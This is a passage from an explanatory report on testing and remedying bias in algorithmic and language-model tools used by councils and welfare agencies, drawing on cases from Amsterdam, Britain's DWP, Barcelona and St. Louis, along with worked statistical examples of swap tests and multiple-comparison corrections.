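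Random visits are not enough if the council adds their results to the same records as the other visits. In the example of the two districts, if a fifth of visits are split equally and the rest follow the squared rule, the east's share of the records still rises from 60% to 65% and then 72%. The council has to keep the results of the random visits separate and compare how often those visits reveal a need in each district.

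Suppose assessors make 400 random visits in each district and find an unmet need on 30% of them in both. The difference between the districts is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. If need were split 60 to 40, as in the council's records, the assessors would expect about 36% in the east and 24% in the west. The council could therefore reject that split and start dividing its visits more equally.

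Data that an institution collects for another purpose can serve the same function, provided that the tool doesn't affect who is included. UK Biobank's blood tests did this for undiagnosed illness. For language models, the equivalent is text from people whom no model has advised. Developers already hold large amounts of human writing from before 2022, but it doesn't cover recent changes, such as a bus route that closed last year.

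## Are the models more biased than the officials and forms they join?

If Mrs Ellis's council stopped using AI summaries, a busy officer would go back to skimming an eleven-year file. Officers have biases and bad days too, and people with their own views designed the forms that officers fill in. So evidence that a tool is biased doesn't justify dropping it unless the council also knows that the alternative is better.

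### The case for algorithms

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that a well-regulated algorithm makes discrimination easier to prove. An official who turns someone down may hide the real reason or not know it. An investigator can't rerun the official's decision with one detail about the applicant changed, but can run that test on an algorithm as often as necessary.

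An investigator can also examine how the developers built the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the formula that scores each applicant, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the formula from past data. The screener may be too complicated to understand from its code, but developers can keep a record of the trainer's target and data. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the racial gap in the health care score to one choice, the use of cost as the target. If hundreds of doctors had picked the patients by instinct, there might have been no single cause to correct.

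Greater accuracy can also help disadvantaged groups. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of New York bail decisions that estimated judges could jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime if they detained the riskiest defendants first. Black and Hispanic people would benefit most, because they make up nine in ten jail inmates. But the estimate shows what is possible in principle, and it assumes that judges would follow the risk ranking.

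Risk scores have a mixed record in American courts. The Center for Justice Innovation's *As AI Shapes the Future, Courts Can Learn from the Past* (2026) describes ProPublica's finding that a score used in Broward County, Florida, rated Black defendants as higher risk even when police did not arrest them again. The Center's own study of more than 175,000 New York defendants found that such scores could reinforce racial disparities, but that more targeted use could reduce both jailing and disparities.

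The argument for algorithms also depends on developers keeping the training data and letting outsiders test the result. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. A council that rents a language model can run swaps on the summaries, but it can't examine the text and ratings used to train the model. The model also has no single target, like next year's costs, that the council could ask the supplier to replace.

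### People and models on the same cases

When researchers compare people and machines on the same cases, the results depend on what they count as the correct answer.

Amsterdam compared its caseworkers with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, which could lead to requests for bank statements or a home visit. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the results with the city's help, using the verdicts of city experts who checked the flagged applications as the correct answers. By that standard, the model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men and, if anything, foreigners less often than Dutch citizens.

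Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The city then changed the weights of its training cases. In tests, this removed much of the gap between nationalities. But in a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening by then, so the city could no longer tell whether the caseworkers would have done better. The city shelved the project that November.

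Unaided workers compare less well in the Colorado child-welfare trial. Without the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score, though some groups in this analysis had as few as 23 Black children. Grimon and Mills, who used hospital records to measure harm, concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and with smaller disparities for Hispanic and low-income children. This conclusion comes from calculations rather than the experiment, because the county could not legally let the score decide.

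Researchers who study language models often treat a professional's judgement as the correct answer. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with 25 emergency doctors on 39,375 cases at a Greek hospital. The best two, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, assigned the same urgency level as the doctor in 61.7% of cases. But this design could not show a model outperforming the doctors, because if a model spotted an emergency that a doctor had missed, the study would have counted it as the model's mistake.

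People also disagree. In the pirate game that Han and colleagues used to study fairness, the model Phi-4 gave the same answer as the person it was paired with 67% of the time, but matched the most common human answer on 82% of questions. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement among people. When the researchers trained two models on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the majority's answer and did not reproduce the range of human answers.

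A model can also show stronger preferences than people do. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that GPT models choosing between immigration applicants favoured people from Germany and France over people from Poland. The models also favoured specialised occupations, such as research scientist, more strongly than humans did.

### Ranking homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with caseworkers and scoring forms. It uses records from St. Louis, where homelessness services score households with the VI-SPDAT questionnaire and a second form that measures medical frailty. The researchers had two models compare pairs of households, then combined the answers into rankings.

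The rankings barely correlated with either form's scores (−0.20 to 0.22). They also changed between runs, whereas a form at least gives the same total for the same answers. When the same model ranked the same households twice, the two rankings had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.48.

The researchers then checked which rankings best predicted who actually received intensive housing help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.69 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the models. For families and young people, none of the forms or models scored above 0.57. But who gets housing also depends on what is vacant that week, so caseworkers' allocations do not reliably show whom they thought most in need. Larger models might do better, but the researchers used models with only seven or eight billion parameters because they could not send confidential records to an outside company.

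Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, later tested three small models for circular judgements, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce circular judgements in a quarter of all groups of three. Qwen repeated its own rankings most reliably, but it usually had the most circular judgements. A council that checked only one kind of consistency could therefore choose a model that fails on the other. The researchers acknowledge that neither check can detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent.

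### Whose definition of basic needs?

The comparison closest to Mrs Ellis's assessment comes from Poland. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using descriptions of fictional people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. The participants rated how well each person functioned. They also answered a question that Polish disability boards must decide: whether the person needs constant or long-term help because of a substantially limited ability to live independently. The regulations explain this in terms of "basic life needs", and a yes can bring a family significant support.

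The researchers looked at whether the judgements were coherent and how the groups differed, without setting a correct answer. Psychologists answered yes in an average of 5.4 cases, physicians in 3.7 and models in 3.6, although the physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning similarly. In interviews, most physicians defined basic life needs as things like getting out of bed, eating and dressing. Most psychologists also included emotional needs, relationships and communication. Most of the models gave definitions much like the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication, but it did not answer yes more often as a result.

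A psychologist on such a board might therefore count Mrs Ellis's wish for company as a basic need, while a physician or a model probably would not. These models would mostly have reinforced the physicians' view instead of providing the independent second opinion that Wodziński and colleagues had hoped for.

The models were not clearly less coherent than the experts. Neither group showed a significant link between how well people were said to function and whether they got support. But the samples were small. Each model also judged 20 versions of the cases while each expert judged only ten, and Wodziński and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the counts for this. If they didn't, the models approved support only about half as often as the physicians.

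### How much evidence is enough?

Even a tool with none of these faults would have to treat some conclusions as established and others as unproven. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that nobody can do this without a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

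Suppose a council has to decide who gets an urgent visit. Let p be the probability that a person will come to serious harm without one, M the cost of missing such a person, and F the cost of an unnecessary visit. If a visit would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 10%, and if it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. At a probability of 15%, Mrs Ellis would get an urgent visit under the first threshold but wait under the second. Data about falls cannot determine which threshold is right. A tool that outputs only "urgent" or "not urgent" applies such a ratio, whether or not anyone at the council chose it.

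Amsterdam's model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If the scores were true probabilities, this cut-off would imply that a needless investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed problem. But more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The scores were therefore probably too high, so the model flagged more applications needlessly than a cut-off of 0.56 would suggest.

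The city also had to decide which errors to equalise. The table shows results for its first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

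The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating. When such rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy every measure at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. Lighthouse Reports calls this choice a question of values and context.

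Inductive risk also applies to judgements about the tools themselves. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that governments might pass up more effective policies if researchers underestimate how well anyone can predict people's lives, and might misallocate public money if researchers overestimate it. A council that rejects a tool as too biased takes a similar risk, because its officers may do worse without it.

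### Can an adviser leave the values to someone else?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do. The same hypothesis may affect many decisions with different stakes. Whether a polio vaccine is free of active virus matters more to someone vaccinating children than to someone vaccinating monkeys, so no single standard of evidence would suit both.

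This is good advice for a predictive score. The tool can report 15%, and the council can set the threshold in public and lower it when more staff are available. Bradshaw gave researchers similar advice about definitions of need.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who says a probability is 15% has accepted that claim, and so must have decided that there was enough evidence for it. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence means accepting a further hypothesis. Whoever is right, an institution still has to decide when it has tested a score well enough to treat it as a probability, as Amsterdam's case shows.

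Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, pointed to choices scientists make before they calculate any probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist classifying a doubtful slide has to consider which mistake would be worse, and the final statistics don't show that choice.

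A case summary consists largely of such choices. If a model leaves out Mrs Ellis's fear of the bath, the summary doesn't include a probability that the omission matters. Similarly, if the tool scores only the risk of hospital admission, the officer can choose any threshold for that risk but has no figure for loneliness. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works best when the people deciding also help choose the outcomes and categories.

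### When is a common assumption legitimate?

An assumption isn't wrong just because it involves values or dominates the training text. Weal, in *AI in public policy*, gives the example of Charles Booth, who mapped poverty in Victorian London street by street. Booth described the lowest class as "vicious, semi-criminal", which would have been a terrible basis for a policy on crime. But a reforming government used his work to support measures such as old age pensions. Weal concludes that the political agenda matters as well as the data.

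Some assumptions are common because they are accurate. A model that assumes an 84-year-old woman with two recent falls may fall again is generalising, as a good assessor would. The assumption becomes a problem if the model sticks to it even when her file shows that someone has since fixed the loose step that caused both falls.

Other assumptions have authority because a public body chose them. American homelessness services must consider vulnerability when allocating housing, whereas medical triage often favours the patients who would benefit most. Pokharel and colleagues accept that the scoring forms have many faults, but note that the decision to use them came from a political process. In a separate test, they showed eight models, including GPT-4, pairs of households described only by their predicted risk of becoming homeless again. All except GPT-3.5 tended to give the more intensive housing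 to the household at lower risk. Many members of the public make the same choice, and it is defensible if the aim is for as few people as possible to become homeless again. But it conflicts with a policy of putting the most vulnerable first, and a model shouldn't change that policy by default.

A democratic decision can still be unfair to a minority, and a form may fail to do what the public wanted. The VI-SPDAT's weak results are a reason to replace the questionnaire, but not necessarily to drop the policy of helping vulnerable people first.

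An assumption that is merely common has a weaker claim. The Polish regulations left "basic life needs" open to interpretation, so physicians who limited the term to bodily needs were not applying a definition the public had chosen. Their view also fits poorly with the World Health Organization's classification of disability, which includes taking part in social life. The view is no more legitimate when a model repeats it. Likewise, if a council's rules allocate care by need, it makes no difference how many people think that someone who fell after drinking deserves less.

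### Can neutrality be approximated?

Jillian Fisher, who led the experiment with partisan budget chatbots, also wrote *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* with Appel and colleagues (2025). They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that it is unattainable. A position midway between left and right is still a position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Training data and human raters also introduce biases, and because a model's answers vary, a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer.

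But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse a question, give related information without answering directly, set out all the reasonable views, or answer and label its bias. Across many conversations, it can treat all users alike or reflect each user's own views, and its developer can publish its known leanings. The eighth is to have many models with different biases, so that people can compare or choose between them.

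These approaches all have drawbacks. A model that sets out every view may give a weak one more credibility than it deserves. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies only that the current share is 30%, it may seem to endorse that figure. Variety among models helps only if they really differ, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

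Fisher and colleagues also tested how models from 2024 and early 2025 handled such questions. GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3% of its answers about political opinions, as the researchers wanted. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, where the researchers thought it should have answered directly. Somebody has to decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement, and that decision isn't neutral either.

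Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible. A government can try to justify its policies without claiming that one way of life is better than another. For example, a council could restore the village bus so that people can go where they like, without judging a sociable old age better than a solitary one. This still assumes that people should be free to choose, but many who disagree about how to live could accept that assumption. They also accept that some people prefer a model with opinions, and that companies have a right to free speech.

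Another objection is that if there is no neutral point, it is unclear what the eight methods bring a model closer to. Two of them also conflict, since a model can't treat all users alike while reflecting each user's views. Fisher and colleagues compare the methods by qualities such as usefulness, safety and fairness, rather than by distance from neutrality. It may be clearer to say that each method limits a particular kind of favouritism. A government that wants to buy "unbiased" AI would then have to specify which kind it wants to limit.

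Mrs Ellis's council could use different methods for different tasks. For her summary, it needs the tool to treat women and men the same. When an officer asks what might help with her loneliness, the council could require the tool to give several reasonable answers, including both the bus and the befriender.

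## How can an institution test for bias before relying on a tool?

Before Mrs Ellis's council can require a tool to treat women and men the same, it needs a way to find out whether the tool already does. It can't simply look this up, because according to Parker, councils have no detailed information on how AI transcription tools compare on bias or accuracy. The council could run its own tests in this order:

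1. Name the decision the tool will inform and the kind of need at stake.
2. Choose a reference for the right answer and write down the reasons for it.
3. Check whether the tool's target or template captures that need.
4. Run counterfactual swaps on local records.
5. Compare errors by group and by category of need.
6. Vary the wording, the language and the task.
7. Test staff and the tool together.
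8. Repeat the tests after every update of the model.

The first steps need little data, but the later ones mean little without them. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn that an audit begun after an institution has chosen a system's objective may certify an unequal policy. For example, the American health care score would have passed a check of whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

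### Choosing what to test against

If the council wants to know how much help at home each resident needs, it could ask experienced assessors to visit 100 residents without seeing the tool's output and list each person's needs, which would record normative need. It could also ask the residents for their own lists, which would record felt need. A summary could match the assessors' list perfectly and still leave out the company Mrs Ellis asked for, so the council has to decide in advance whether that counts as an error.

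Every reference used to test a tool reflects the values of the people who produced it. If the assessors assume that a daughter living nearby will do the washing, a tool that assumes the same gets full marks. Keeping both lists makes such shared assumptions easier to notice.

The council can also use the lists to check the proxy. If the tool produces a score, the council can see whether people with equal scores have equally serious needs. If it fills in a template, the council can count the needs that have no box.

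It also helps to write down what a good result would look like. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam wanted its welfare model to produce fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection, and to avoid bias and do better than the city's caseworkers. In the live pilot, investigations mostly increased and the share that found a problem barely changed, so the city could tell that the model had failed against these goals.

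### What counterfactual fairness requires

The idea behind counterfactual swaps is stricter than the test itself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a tool counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. A is the attribute, X is the rest of the record, and U stands for background facts that nobody recorded and that the attribute did not cause. Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the output the person would have received with the attribute a′ and the same background. In words, each output must be as likely for this person as it would have been if they had belonged to the other group.

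For this calculation, an analyst infers U from the record, changes the attribute, and then recalculates everything that depends on the attribute, including the rest of the record. A simple swap skips the recalculation and changes only the words that reveal the person's gender.

A swap test and a test of counterfactual fairness can give opposite results. Suppose women ask the council for help once for each need, while men make two fewer requests than they have needs. A man with six needs then has four requests on file. A tool that ignores gender and counts requests gives him a score of 4. Changing "he" to "she" in his file doesn't change the score, so the tool passes the swap test. But if he had been a woman, he would have made six requests and scored 6, so the tool is not counterfactually fair. A tool that adds two points for men would score him 6 in both cases, which is counterfactually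 fair, but it would fail the swap test because changing "he" to "she" would lower his score to 4.

Kusner and colleagues also use car insurance to show that deleting an attribute such as race can create unfairness. If people of one race tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others, a formula that uses the car's colour but not race will overcharge them.

The full definition requires a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Nobody can tell from Mrs Ellis's file whether, as a man, she would have had a bigger pension or asked for the grab rail sooner. For a summary, the simple swap is probably more useful anyway, because the file is already written and the council wants to know whether the tool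 would summarise it differently for a man.

Neither version of the swap test measures whether the advice is good. A tool can pass and still recommend too little care for everyone, as with the villagers' four hours.

### Running swaps on local records

A council could copy the method used in Rickman's study of care summaries. Rickman first had a language model reproduce each record with its spelling and punctuation corrected, so that both versions would start from equally clean text. The model then swapped the gender, and a program compared the two versions sentence by sentence and rejected any pair whose word counts differed, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". Rickman (2024) published the code in *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc*.

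The programs used to measure bias need testing too. Rickman planned to use three programs that rate how positive a text is, and first tested them on the original pairs of records, which were identical except for gender, before looking at any summaries. One program gave significantly different ratings to the two versions, so Rickman dropped it. The other two passed, but their ratings of the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, which suggests that they were measuring quite different things. Counts of specific words and health conditions were easier to interpret.

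Suppose the council has 500 pairs, and the tool marks each version as urgent or not urgent. These invented results show how to analyse the tool's ratings.

| | Woman's version urgent | Woman's version not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Man's version urgent** | 100 | 40 |
| **Man's version not urgent** | 20 | 340 |

The tool marked 140 of the men's versions as urgent (28%) and 120 of the women's (24%), a difference of 4 percentage points. The 440 pairs with matching labels say nothing about which gender the tool favours. If gender made no difference, the other 60 should split about evenly, like tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

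χ² = (40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 400 ÷ 60 = 6.67

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 100 tests (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the council can be fairly sure there is a gap but not sure how big it is.

Pairing the records makes the test much more sensitive. If the council had compared 500 men with 500 different women and found the same 28% and 24%, the p-value would have been about 0.15. More pairs also make it more sensitive. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the split would have been 8 to 4 and the p-value about 0.25. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair.

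An even split can also hide a problem. If the tool marked 30 records urgent only in the man's version and another 30 only in the woman's, the average difference would be zero, but 60 people's priority would still have changed. To find out whether gender or chance caused the changes, the council can run the same version twice and count how many labels change.

### When there are many comparisons

A council that tests several groups and several kinds of need soon has dozens of results, and some will look significant by chance. If a tool has no bias and the council runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

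A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Rickman also used. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ (i ÷ m) × 0.05

That result and every result with a smaller p-value count as findings. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the findings at or below 5%. In the example of the 500 pairs, the p-value of about 0.01 would miss the limit of 0.0025 if it were the smallest of 20, but would just meet the limit of 0.01 if it were the fourth smallest.

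The correction made a visible difference to the results of *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which examined four million job applications screened by software from one company, pymetrics. The software scored applicants on how they played online games. American regulators often use a four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when the researchers tested 772 positions separately, 136 (17.6%) failed the rule for Black applicants. After the correction, 82 (10.6%) still failed.

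The corrected figure is better for describing the software as a whole. But a correction hides some real problems, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to a regulator deciding whom to investigate. A council could use the uncorrected results as a list of what to retest on fresh records.

### What an average can hide

A ratio of success rates can be misleading when mistakes are rare but serious. Suppose a tool recognises 98% of men's urgent needs and 95% of women's. The ratio is 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Yet the tool misses women's urgent needs two and a half times as often as men's (5% compared with 2%).

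Suppose each file contains 20 relevant facts, and summaries keep an average of 19.9 for men and 19.8 for women. The tool then omits one more fact per ten women than per ten men, but the averages don't show whether that fact is a trivial detail or that a woman's son hits her. The council therefore has to count omissions by category of need, and someone has to read the worst ones.

The institution should also break down results by place. DRJ's *Why Emergency Management’s AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements* describes a hypothetical county where software cuts the average ambulance response time while waits in a poor district get longer. A council that checks only average results for home care could similarly miss worse results in remote villages.

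### Changing the question, the staff and the model

Lukk found that the same model can favour different groups when it rates people one at a time than when it ranks them together, so the council should test the model on the task its officers will give it. If officers write their own requests, the council should collect some of these requests and run the same records through each. If the council assesses residents who speak other languages, it needs test cases in those languages, checked by people who speak them.

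Models may also show less bias when a test is obvious. In Lukk's experiment, the racial gap was more than three times as large when the comparison was disguised. The council should therefore submit the man's and woman's versions separately, mixed in with ordinary files. Even then, a tool that ignores names and pronouns might react to dialect.

Testing the staff and the tool together shows whether differences between summaries change the care people are offered. The council could give some officers the summary of the man's version and others the summary of the woman's, and compare the hours they offer. If the hours offered have a standard deviation of four hours a week, detecting a difference of half an hour a week with 80% power would take about 1,000 independent decisions for each version. Few councils could do that alone, but several using the same tool could pool their results. An easier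 test is to remove an important fact from some practice summaries and see how many officers notice.

These results apply only to the version the council tested. Lukk notes that companies regularly update the model behind a given name, and used fixed, dated versions where available. The council can keep its test records and run them again after each update. Cases and staff also change, so it should repeat the tests from time to time even if the supplier says the tool has not changed.

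### What auditors could see in Barcelona

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. The data, from 2017 to 2022, covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

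An audit that stopped there would have found no gender gap, but for full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men reached the shortlist. For part-time jobs, the figures were 12.1% and 11.7%. Women were also less likely than men to be shortlisted for jobs paying more than €15,000, but not for those paying less.

These differences in outcomes aren't necessarily errors. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell had no reference for who should have been shortlisted. A quarter of the records also lacked the candidate's gender.

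The cause was even harder to establish. The vendor did not share its matching rules or any fairness tests with the agency or the auditor. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which keywords they used or whom the platform left out. The gaps could have come from the pool of candidates, the platform, the staff or some combination.

No candidates aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older candidates may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Swaps on the remaining records would not have revealed their absence.

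An audit's result can also depend on its date. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the share of all candidates shortlisted roughly halved. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the process had become fairer or just more competitive.

### An audit by the department that runs the model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to decide which requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should check for fraud. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports the department's own fairness assessment, which compares how often the model referred people in each group for a check and how often staff then refused payment. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely as in the comparison group.

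| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers it a good sign when both figures point in the same direction, as they do for the youngest claimants. It saw a problem with the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals and decided to retrain the model. But it found "minimal concerns" of discrimination overall and kept the model running.

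The gaps look more serious under the measure Amsterdam chose, which is the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. Since referrals of non-UK nationals were no more likely to be correct, these claimants were at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to face a needless check. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio was at least 2.8. A check that ended in approval typically delayed payment by only a day, though.

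The reference standard also has a weakness, because a referral counts as "correct" whenever staff refuse the payment. If staff are too suspicious of foreign claimants, the model will look more accurate for those claimants than it is. To guard against staff simply following the model, DWP sensibly mixes in randomly chosen low-risk requests and doesn't tell staff the risk rating or that the model made the referral.

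Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department measured. Too few of the claimants the model rated high-risk had answered the department's optional equality questions, so it could not test for differences by race, for instance, or by combinations of characteristics such as age and sex.

### Getting access

Outsiders have had trouble checking DWP's conclusions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier analysis, from February 2024, became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request. DWP also withholds the model's name and version from its public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, so it is hard to tell whether a published test still applies.

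The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, learned more. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes a site visit and discussions of classified information, which satisfied the IMA that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. It concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. But leaving nationality out of a model does not guarantee equal results, as the referral figures show. The public can't check the IMA's conclusion, because the IMA could publish only a general account of its reasons and the referral figures don't separate EU citizens from other foreigners.

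Amsterdam let outsiders test its model without handing over residents' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, journalists sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists then compared results for eight characteristics before and after the city adjusted the model, and found that the adjustment for nationality had widened a gap affecting full-time parents. This is a good reason to retest every group after fixing a problem for one.

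This arrangement still relied on the city to report the totals honestly. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, so some of its new results differed slightly from the published ones. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and thinks remote access could become a template for auditing public algorithms.

Few outsiders get that much help. For an earlier investigation of Rotterdam's welfare algorithm, Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, the model file and the code. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) reports that officials eventually sent key information by accident. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

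The agreement behind the pymetrics study shows how much access and independence a company can accept giving researchers. The researchers received applicants' scores and outcomes, and pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto their work, although they had to keep some company information confidential. They could also ask the company to run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. But the records end in December 2022 and the access ended in December 2025, so testing a later version would require a new agreement.

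## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

If the council finds a problem in its tests, it can try to change the data behind the tool, the model, the requests officers type or how officers use its answers. Researchers have measured improvements from all four kinds of remedy, but mostly in scores and survey responses rather than in the help people receive.

### Changing the data

Giving the American health care score a better target to predict removed most of the measured racial gap, but a council can't make that kind of change to a language model it rents.

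Local records help only if they show what people need. A tool that learns from the council's records of village care will predict four hours again. A model built for a particular country isn't necessarily better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how people in different countries would answer the World Values Survey. Models built for Arabic, Hindi and Russian speakers came no closer to the real answers than GPT-5.4, but they were also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how much local text helps by itself.

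Reweighting keeps the same records but makes some count more than others in training. Suppose a city has 100 past welfare cases, half of them from people with Western nationalities. Staff judged 20 of the Western cases and 30 of the others worth investigating. If nationality and the verdict were unrelated, there would be 25 of each. The usual method therefore gives each of the 20 a weight of 25/20, or 1.25, and each of the 30 a weight of 25/30, or 0.83. Among the cases judged not worth investigating, each Western case gets 0.83 and each of the others gets 1.25. The weighted data then contain no overall link between nationality and the verdict, whether the original link came from prejudice or from a real difference.

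### Amsterdam's Smart Check experiment

Amsterdam applied reweighting to Smart Check, its model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

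The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 items, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each item contributed to a score. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

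The city tested the first model in 2022, reweighted the training data, and then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the adjusted model in a live pilot in 2023. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
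| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Before the pilot, the city's internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but the pilot did not confirm this.

Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. The cut-off was probably too low, which would explain why investigations increased but not why different groups were wrongly flagged. The reversal may have happened because the weights corrected a pattern in old cases and new applicants differed from old ones. Chance may also have contributed. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a gap that large would arise in about one in 13 pilots even without underlying bias. The true rate of wrongful flags may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

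The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

### Why fairness measures conflict

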